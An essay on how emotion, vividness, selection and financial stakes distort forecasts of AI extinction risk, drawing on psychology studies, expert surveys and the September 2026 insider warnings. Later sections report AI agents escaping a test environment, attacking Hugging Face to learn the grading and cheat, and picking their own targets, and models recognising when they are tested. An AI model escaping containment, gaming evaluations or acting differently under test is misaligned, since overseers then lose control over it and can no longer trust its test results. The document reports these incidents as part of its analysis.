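There is almost no evidence on how accurately AI systems forecast events decades away. These systems have not existed long enough for anyone to check such forecasts. Testing them on past events is difficult because instructing a model to ignore what happened does not work reliably. Researchers would need a model trained without any information about modern events.

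For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, sensibly citing the number of viruses and the slowness of drug trials. It added that the goal was extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast AI advances by 2040, and so would any answer the system gave about human extinction.

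## Experiments on how emotion changes the judgement of risk

People's forecasts of extinction may depend on their feelings as well as on the evidence. Nobody can measure this effect directly, because the true risk is unknown. Psychologists have instead studied judgements of ordinary dangers, changing people's feelings while keeping the facts the same. Emotion sometimes raised estimates of risk and sometimes lowered them. Several famous results weakened or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

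### A sad story and an unrelated danger

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had some students read a news story about one person's death from a cause such as leukaemia, fire or murder. All the students then estimated how many Americans die each year from a list of causes. Those who had read a sad story gave higher estimates than those who had not, and the increase was about as large for causes unrelated to the story as for similar ones. A cheerful story lowered the estimates. A single death is almost no evidence about how many Americans die of leukaemia, and none about how many die in floods, so mood probably explains most of the change.

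Another possible explanation, the availability heuristic, cannot easily account for the rise in estimates of other dangers. The heuristic means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In research from the 1970s by Paul Slovic and others, people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. Accidents make the news more often than heart attacks do. But a story about a fire should make only fires easier to recall, not other dangers.

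Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested whether people judge risks by recalling cases or by relying on their feelings. When students judged how often people die of various causes, the best predictor was how many cases they could recall among people they knew. Feelings mattered more when the students rated how risky each cause was. People who estimate the risk of extinction from superintelligence have no such cases to recall, so their feelings may matter more.

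In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* (Masters, Lloyd and Starmer, 2024), participants watched a wildlife film, a frightening scene from *The Shining*, or 1990s news reports about BSE. They then priced two real-money gambles for £12, one with a 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. The BSE reports affected men's prices more than the horror film did, although the gambles had nothing to do with beef, and the effect was stronger when the odds were unknown. Neither clip affected women's prices. Participants' reported fear did not predict their prices, so the experiment doesn't show that fear was the cause. Other researchers who tried to change people's appetite for risk by reminding them of good or bad experiences found no systematic effect.

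### Why people think useful things are safe

People who use the affect heuristic judge how risky something is by how it makes them feel. They will tend to rate a technology they like as both useful and safe, and one they dislike as both useless and dangerous. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this by giving some people less time to think. They asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. About half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating.

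The average correlation between ratings of an item's benefit and its risk was −0.37 for students under time pressure and −0.12 for those without it. A correlation of −1 would mean that students who thought an item more beneficial always thought it less risky. The correlation changed most for alcoholic drinks, from 0.07 without time pressure to −0.71 with it. The evidence was weaker when Finucane and colleagues calculated a correlation for each student across the items. Those correlations averaged −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

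Their second experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. They gave 213 American students a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text mentioned no benefits.

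Results varied a lot around these averages. Across all the texts, only half of the attempts changed the rating they were meant to change. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and stayed the same in the rest. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment twice with larger samples and confirmed the main result, except that reading about low benefits did not make people see more risk. In the original experiment, two of the three low-benefit cases had also failed to fit the prediction. The replication did not cover the time-pressure experiment.

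The affect heuristic could distort both reassurances and warnings about AI. Someone delighted by AI's medical discoveries may conclude that AI is safe, even though a system able to design medicines may also be able to design poisons. Someone who despises AI companies may believe both that their products are useless and that those products will soon overpower humanity. Useless chatbots can still do harm, but a system that could overpower humanity would have to be very capable.

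### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Two qualities accounted for most of the differences in how hazards were rated. "Dread" combined a feeling of horror with lack of control and the potential for mass death, while "unknown risk" covered hazards that were new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm.

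The public rated hazards that scored high on dread as riskier, whereas experts' ratings followed annual deaths more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first for risk and X-rays 22nd. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

Superintelligence would presumably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so people should expect to find it frightening whatever its true probability of causing harm. But the public's ratings were partly reasonable. A danger that could kill everyone at once differs from one that kills a steady few thousand people a year, and annual death counts would not show the difference until it was too late. The potential for mass death doesn't make a small probability larger, but it is a good reason to care more about it.

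### When the probability hardly matters

Strong feelings can also make people ignore how likely an event is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, which arouses much less feeling, the median answers were $1 and $18. A person who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one, so $7 is about 70 times too much.

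Another of their experiments offered 40 people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people. This time 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

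The shock experiment is more relevant to warnings, but Klein and colleagues did not repeat it. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the paper's experiments. Experiments on medicines with unpleasant side effects also suggest that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. The general idea is therefore plausible, but the exact figures are too uncertain to rely on. If the idea holds for AI, a reader who pictures human extinction may react in much the same way to a risk of 0.1% as to one of 10%. Yet a precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is worthwhile only against the larger risk.

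### Fear, anger and estimates of risk

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they may push estimates of risk in opposite directions. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and avoided risks, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. This was true both of people who were often fearful or angry and of people the experimenters had made fearful or angry. Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger but not with fear.

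Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and others ran a similar experiment on nearly 1,000 Americans. Those prompted to feel angry gave lower estimates of future dangers than those prompted to feel afraid. On average, participants put the chance that terrorists would hurt them personally in the next year at about 20%. At that rate, terrorists would have hurt more than 50 million Americans, but the real number was tiny. People who share a fear can therefore hugely overestimate a danger, although the attacks also gave them good reason to think terrorism more likely than before.

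A replication with 780 Americans, *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025), supported only part of the original theory. Fear and anger had the expected links with optimism in general, but not with optimism about negative events or with willingness to take risks. Extinction is a negative event, so it is uncertain whether angry people will underestimate its risk.

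### Distant harms and very large numbers

People tend to feel little about harms that seem far away. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance, and it can come from time, place, unfamiliar victims or doubt about whether an event will happen. Extinction from AI has been distant for most people in at least two of these ways, since it seems hypothetical and, until recently, seemed a matter for future generations.

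Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, tested messages about AI on the public. Stories about extinction engaged people less than stories about lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction stories and their own lives. The results are useful to campaigners, but people can believe a message that doesn't engage them.

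The number of victims may also make little difference. In a survey from the early 1990s, Americans said how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average changed little as the number of birds rose a hundredfold: $80 to save 2,000, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. However, the payments were hypothetical, and people may have just named a reasonable sum for a good cause.

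In a related 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave an average of $2.38 to help one named African girl, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maximilian Maier and others repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no such difference. There is therefore stronger evidence that people respond weakly to large numbers than that they respond more to one named victim.

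Insensitivity to scale can make a warning seem less important than it is. An event that killed all 8.3 billion people would kill ten times as many as one that barely met the definition of a catastrophe, but few people will feel ten times as alarmed. A reader could therefore overreact to a small probability of extinction and also underestimate how much worse extinction would be than a smaller catastrophe, and these errors don't reliably cancel out.

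### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

The editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, have argued that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If attention is limited, frightening stories about the future might make readers care less about present harms such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

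Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, present harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups shown headlines read similar prose.

The extinction headlines modestly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The question combined likelihood and capability, so the ratings don't show how much anyone's probability estimate changed.

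The evidence on distraction was mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing several hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, impact ratings rose by 0.11, which was indistinguishable from zero. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose slightly, if they changed at all. The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers, at least in the minutes after they see the headlines.

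The results don't show whether extinction stories distract newspapers or governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still an open question. Those effects could differ from the effects on readers, who can worry about two risks at once, because a regulator has to divide a limited number of inspectors between them.

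Participants in the third experiment considered existential risks much less likely than present harms. Yet they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal if they happened, although the existential risks threatened all of humanity. This could be another case of insensitivity to scale, or it could be an effect of the ten-point rating scale, because someone who gives widespread job losses a 9 can give the end of humanity at most a 10.

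### An audience before and after a talk

Headlines take seconds to read, so a longer and more personal argument might have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event in March 2026 at which Nate Soares summarised the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the moderator, Greg Kestin, for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, in surveys both before and after the event.

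The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. That looks like a jump of 20 percentage points, but the average, calculated from the middle of each band, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change. People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
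|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because the arguments were new to them, which would be reasonable, or because they were easier to persuade. The survey can't show which explanation is right. It did not measure emotion, and no comparison group heard a sceptic or read the same arguments in plain prose. Only two experts lowered their estimates, so the experts' result could easily be due to chance.

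Kestin and Soares ran the event and wrote the study. People became more confident as they changed their estimates, which Kestin and Soares regard as further evidence that the changes were genuine. The changes may well have been genuine, but a stirring speech can also make people confident of something false. The study's likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 compares a general tendency to raise estimates with an equal chance of raising or lowering them. This is strong evidence that opinions moved, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

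This self-selected audience was already worried, so a calmer audience might have reacted differently. A practised advocate's talk would be persuasive whether or not its conclusion was true, so someone who expects to be persuaded should also allow for that beforehand.

### Should a vivid incident change an estimate?

Suppose an AI system copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control, and engineers need a day to shut it down. Someone who had put the risk of catastrophe at 2% sees the news and now feels it must be 20%. To judge whether the incident justifies that change, they have to compare how likely such an incident was if AI will lead to catastrophe with how likely it was if AI won't.

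Suppose the listener would have put the chance of at least one such incident in a year at 60% if AI were on course for catastrophe and 30% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the estimate should rise from 2% to about 4%. A rise to 20% would need a ratio of about 12, but even if the incident were certain in a dangerous world, a 30% chance of it in a safe one would limit the ratio to 3.3 and the estimate to about 6%. Unless the details of the incident were less likely than that in a safe world, the rest of the rise must come from the feeling.

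By the same reasoning, a year without an incident should lower the estimate from 2% to about 1.2%. Quiet years don't make the news, so someone who reacts only to incidents will become steadily more worried even if the danger is constant. Watching the same footage repeatedly may also increase fear without providing any new evidence.

Vivid events can still be good evidence about a risk. The first cat with BSE upset people, but it was also informative, because the reassuring comparison with scrapie had implied that such a case was unlikely. A dull table in a technical report could be equally informative if it showed that AI systems had begun to evade their operators a hundred times as often. To judge frightening statements, including the public warnings of September 2026, people can similarly ask how likely experts would have been to make them if the risk were low.

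Fear can still be a good reason to look for evidence. The nurses who sensed infections before blood tests detected them were responding to real signs. When an incident frightens an AI researcher, it is worth finding out which detail caused the fear and whether it would also be common in a safe system.

### Correcting for emotion

The simplest remedy is to take more time, and Finucane and colleagues' first experiment gives it some support. Another is to name the feeling before making the estimate. Masters and colleagues waited until after the gambles to ask how the clips had made participants feel, because earlier research had found that labelling a feeling weakens its effect on later decisions. In the best-known example, from 1983, people said they were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but not if the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. Nine later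 tests of how mood affects life satisfaction found little or no effect, so that example is now weak evidence for naming the feeling.

Writing down an estimate beforehand prevents people from misremembering what they used to think. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. Someone who relies on memory after an AI incident may similarly think they were always worried, and not notice how much their estimate has changed.

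A written estimate can also make people stubborn. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people who had written down their own judgement of a line's length were less likely to give in to a group that was wrong, but the same commitment could make them resist a group that was right. Neither study involved fear, so the main reason to write an estimate down is to make any later change visible. A forecaster who has written "2%" can at least work out how strong the new evidence would have to be to justify 20%.

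**Restating the claim without imagery** has mixed support. In a study by Slovic and others, clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that the patient had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. Both statements give the same risk, but the first probably made the clinicians picture violent people. This shows that imagery can change a decision, but it doesn't show which decision was right.

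*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder change in wording on 815 Americans. Some read articles that described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and others read versions without such language. The wording made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI, safety testing or the technology's overall effect. A separate group read articles about severe dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially. Removing human-like verbs is therefore not enough to remove the effect of a warning. But the frightening articles contained both arguments and dramatic language, including a ticking clock and a comparison with nuclear weapons, so the experiment does not show which changed people's minds.

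A useful restatement also adds what the image leaves out. Soares's "the last human drawing the last breath" could become "AI causes the death of every human by 2050, if companies build superintelligence with present methods", which a listener can give a probability. But plain wording may make eight billion deaths feel like a statistic. It is safer to estimate the probability from the plain version and then multiply it by the size of the loss on paper than to rely on feeling for either.

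**Asking what to expect if the risk were low** has the best experimental support of the three, although the experiment concerned prejudice and not fear. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Each side tended to find fault with the study it disliked. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce this bias, but asking them whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its result had been the opposite largely removed it.

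For an AI incident, the equivalent is to estimate how often it would happen if the danger were low. In the earlier example, this was 30%, the number a frightened person is most likely to leave out. Someone reassured by a quiet year should instead ask how likely a quiet year would have been if the danger were high. In the example, this was 40%, so a quiet year should make them only a little calmer.

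## What closeness to the technology does to judgement

Employees of AI companies know the newest systems better than anyone else, but they also have more at stake in what the public believes about those systems. AI researchers may be calm because they have a product to sell or because they know that the danger is small. Those who are frightened may have been influenced by frightened colleagues, or they may have seen something that outsiders have not.

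### The certainty trough

In his research on the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the most confident people were officers and officials who supported the missiles but took the engineers' figures as given. The engineers who designed the systems had doubts about their accuracy, because they knew which assumptions nobody had tested. Opponents of the missiles had the greatest doubts. Some of them favoured bombers, and they pointed out that the missiles had flown along test ranges but never over the North Pole towards the Soviet Union. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), which grew out of this research, MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect people to trust a technology more the better they know it.

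A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology starts high among the builders, dips to a trough among the committed users and peaks among the opponents. NASA's managers, who thought the space shuttle a thousand times safer than its engineers did, would be at the bottom of the trough. One likely reason for this pattern is that people pass on a figure more readily than the doubts behind it. An engineer who reports an accuracy of 200 metres knows how uncertain the number is, but the official who reads it sees only "200 metres".

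By contrast, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that scientists who build computer models of the climate could be too attached to what they had made, and that a user could be the one with doubts. Inkstain's *Trusting the Models* (2006), a blog post about her study to which Lahsen replied, includes an excerpt in which a scientist who used the models complained that their developers had built a shell around themselves that kept outside ideas out. Lahsen wrote that she was arguing against MacKenzie's trough, but she didn't want readers to use her study to attack modellers unfairly. Many of them knew the danger, and one had remarked that a modeller could easily get a bad name by publishing whatever the model produced.

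Another reader of the blog suggested that rivalry limits the damage, since modellers who go easy on their own model will probably be hard on everyone else's. AI companies seem to behave in this way. In CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the warnings of September 2026, describes colleagues there who understood the stakes but thought they had to build the technology themselves because no one else would act responsibly. Kohout (2026), drawing on experience of building AI in companies and universities, similarly writes in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* that many leaders in the industry expect disaster from other companies' work and great benefits from their own.

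The trough is harder to apply to AI than to missiles, because "confidence" in AI can mean either expecting it to work well or trusting it to do what its makers intend. An inaccurate missile is a failure, so doubting that it works is much the same as doubting the programme. But people can fear AI because they are confident it will work, or be calm because they doubt it will ever work well enough to be dangerous. The trough concerns the second kind of confidence, so it gives some reason to expect the engineers who train AI models to be less sure of controlling them than the managers who sell them are, but no reason to expect either group to be right about how powerful AI will become.

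### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel compares three groups at different distances from AI. The table's overall estimates of catastrophe come from Insider.gr, a Greek news site that drew on a Bloomberg article. They date from late spring 2026 and do not assume any particular speed of progress. The other rows come from the institute's survey a few weeks earlier.

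| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Average rating of AI's impact by 2040 (electricity = 8) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | not given |
| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 2.4% | not given |

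The public expects AI to do less, to take longer to do it, and to have worse results than the other groups expect, so its pessimism is probably not mainly a fear of superintelligence. Only 48.6% of the public think AI will make people better at solving problems, compared with 72.7% of experts. But about two-thirds of each group expect AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships.

The group in the middle of the first row is the most positive, as the certainty trough would predict. But that group is superforecasters, who are not committed users of AI and may be optimistic because most past fears about technology did not come true. To test the trough properly, a survey would have to separate the people who train models, the businesses that sell or depend on them, and researchers who favour a different kind of AI. The panel's published averages combine company staff with academics,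 economists and policy researchers. The interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, which come closest to a direct comparison, found academics more sceptical than company researchers.

The gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on who counts as an expert. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'. In the 2026 panel, it is about twice as high. The superforecasters' figure hardly changed, while the experts' fell from 12% to 5%. The fall is more likely because the tournament attracted unusually worried experts, many of them connected with effective altruism, than because experts grew calmer during four years in which AI advanced faster than either group had predicted.

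### What insiders can see

Staff at AI companies use new systems before the public does, and sometimes before specialist testers do. CBS News reports that in early September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with safety bodies outside the United States. These include Britain's AI Security Institute, which is among the best in the world at testing new systems. Coxon said in an interview that models now often recognise when someone is testing them and take this into account, and that this had become a routine part of his work. An outsider who sees only the test results might miss it.

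But working for a company does not guarantee early knowledge of its failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about it. The most detailed findings came from METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI invited to investigate and that had access to the records. The Czech news site SMARTmania reports that the groups counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test would be graded and to cheat on it.

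Insiders often combine observations that few outsiders could make with forecasts that insiders are not specially equipped to make. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, did both in his reply to Coxon's resignation. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. He would know if Anthropic had such a plan, so his statement is strong evidence that it doesn't. He also put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. That number depends on governments, rival companies and the behaviour of systems that don't yet exist, and nobody has had practice in predicting these. A listener who had assumed that the companies knew how to control superintelligence should change their mind after reading his message, even if they ignore the percentage.

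### Who joins and who leaves

People who work on AI differed from everyone else before they saw any secret evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 graduates believe AI will soon be immensely powerful and dangerous. Half of these believers join AI companies, hoping to make AI safer or to take part in something important, while a tenth of the other 900 graduates join. The companies then employ 50 believers and 90 others, so 36% of their staff hold a view that 10% of graduates hold, before anyone has learned anything from working there.

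Kohout argues that this kind of selection explains much of what insiders believe. In Kohout's account, people who expect AI to bring utopia and people who expect it to end humanity draw on the same ideology, which holds that superintelligence is coming and will decide humanity's future. Kohout says these ideas are closer to a religion than to scientific theories. Organisations that share them recruit able young people at universities, and Kohout has met believers throughout a career in AI.

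Selection into the field is a good reason not to treat agreement among insiders as many separate discoveries, but it doesn't suggest that their shared belief is false. People who become doctors, for example, already believe, correctly, that disease is dangerous. Kohout is right that many assumptions about superintelligence still need testing, but events have since supported some beliefs that insiders brought with them, such as the expectation of very fast progress.

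Staff at AI companies are also self-selected, because anyone who thinks AI is a passing fashion has little reason to join and anyone who comes to think the work is indefensible has a reason to leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Those who stay therefore need to justify staying, which may lead them to overestimate how much good they do. Departures also make the remaining staff calmer on average, even if no individual becomes calmer.

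A better way to separate knowledge from selection would be to follow researchers who join AI companies. An investigator could ask them on their first day, and again a year later, how likely they think serious harm from AI is, and compare their answers with those of similar people who stayed at universities. If the new employees became more worried during that year, after seeing unreleased systems, the cause would be either what they had learned or the influence of colleagues. If they were just as worried when they arrived, selection would explain their views.

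### What the speakers stand to gain

Owning shares in an AI company can give someone a financial reason either to warn about the technology or to reassure people about it. Claiming that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity may impress investors, while claiming that it is safe will reassure customers. But a warning that leads governments to restrict the technology could cost shareholders a great deal.

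Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might reach about $2 trillion. Days after Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out listing his own company in 2026, mainly because of growing worries about safety. Globes could not tell whether Coxon had caused the delay or only prompted Altman to announce one that OpenAI had already planned. Either way, a public alarm about safety did not obviously help OpenAI raise money.

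Colleagues' approval may matter as much as money. A safety researcher who concluded that the danger was small would risk losing friends and a vocation as well as a job. A researcher who builds models and concluded that the danger was large would have to face having contributed to it. Coxon added that pressure to sound reasonable makes public statements too mild. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, though, and a worried person may remember the frightened colleagues best.

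### Are the warnings marketing?

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions that sceptics commonly suspect AI companies of talking about threats to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Warnings designed as marketing would stress the power of the technology, present the company as the safest one to build it, come from people who keep a stake in its success, and require little sacrifice from them. The statements of September 2026 fit this description to very different degrees.

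Coxon resigned on 8 September. His posts said that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight", claims that could have come from an advertisement. Little else in his case fits the theory. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, staff have to stay six months before they own any, and Coxon had been there for four. If he had waited two more months, he could have kept some shares and given the same warning.

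Coxon did have something to gain, since more than 100 million people saw his posts and he still owned shares in OpenAI. But those shares would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning, so marketing is a poor explanation for it. As the arithmetic of costly warnings showed, a sacrifice is mainly evidence that the speaker is sincere. Coxon's knowledge was also limited, as he said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, and outsiders can judge that argument almost as well as he can.

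Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less by making his statement the next day. Part of it suits his employer, since he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he gave the 10% as a personal view and later said that the risk from today's models was low. That would also suit a company that sells those models, although someone who fears superintelligence might say the same. But it is hard to see what a company would gain by having the head of the relevant research admit, shortly before a share sale, that there is no plan.

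Paul Christiano's statement, reported on 10 September, was significant because he now thought the danger could be very near. Another general warning from him would be almost no evidence, since he had worried about AI for many years. Chivers notes that in 2016 Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano's new seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent gave him a reason not to embarrass the company, and perhaps also a reason to show his independence from it.

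### Amodei's change of position

The marketing theory best fits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay that, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of civilization-level damage from superhuman AI unless people intervened quickly and wisely. Quartz wrote that it also read as a "positioning statement". The essay described AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which presents it as a threat but also makes the product sound impressive. Amodei also argued then that nobody could stop or substantially slow the technology because authoritarian countries would carry on, a convenient argument for someone building it.

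On 12 September Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Singh (2026) reports his two reasons in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had chosen targets that nobody gave them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Amodei had not changed his mind suddenly. Months before Coxon resigned, Semafor had reported Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or pause.

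Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first. It will give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety measures and report incidents. The second step is an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third is an agreement among governments worldwide. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, observes that no AI company had made such a commitment on its own before, but calls the measures modest. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought the proposal inadequate. He thinks companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop without waiting for the others.

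The essay still has elements of a sales pitch. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes Amodei's belief that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. A general slowdown might also help a leading company keep its lead or a lagging one catch up. So Amodei's words alone are weak evidence. His commitment will become stronger evidence if the evaluators publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, or if the company delays a profitable model because of them. His forecast about the internet is at least specific enough to check in 2027, though company leaders' forecasts have tended to come true late.

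Coxon, Hubinger, Christiano and Amodei all spoke within five days, but a listener shouldn't count them as four independent sources. Hubinger was answering Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano and Amodei had been co-authors. The four had many of the same colleagues and had read the same arguments. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development, so concern extends beyond a few famous people. But signing a letter is easy, and people can want such tools without expecting extinction.

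### Twelve interviews

Later that month Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half. Nanda gave his figure of at least 10%. When asked about marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

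Palisade says that the sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and had so far released 12. The only interviewee from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who left because he thought AI needed real government oversight and went on to lead Palisade. The 12 videos show how thoughtful insiders explain their fears, but not how common those fears are.

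The AI Impacts survey is a better guide to what researchers think, despite its low response rate. Its median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment matches the lower end of Nanda's range, although his range covers only extinction. This suggests that researchers outside Palisade's contacts also hold views like Nanda's, but Irving's estimate of about 50% is well above what most researchers say.

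### The same questions for the sceptics

Yann LeCun helped to invent the kind of neural network that learned to recognise images, and he knows neural networks as well as anyone. Since leaving Meta he has had no inside view of the most advanced language models. He has founded a company that is developing AI on different principles and stands to benefit if language models turn out to be a dead end. He is in the same position as MacKenzie's bomber enthusiasts, who doubted missiles partly because they were committed to bombers. But they were right that nobody had tested a missile over the Pole, so a rival can notice real weaknesses that committed users overlook.

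LeCun's record on language models is mixed. In 2022 he said that text alone would never teach a model that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and within about a year models could answer such questions. This should reduce trust in his view of what the technology can't do. His reasons for calm about extinction are partly separate. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Engineers improved jet engines by studying crashes, so the comparison holds only if the first serious failures of powerful AI are small enough to learn from, and knowing what shares LeCun owns does not help to settle whether they will be.

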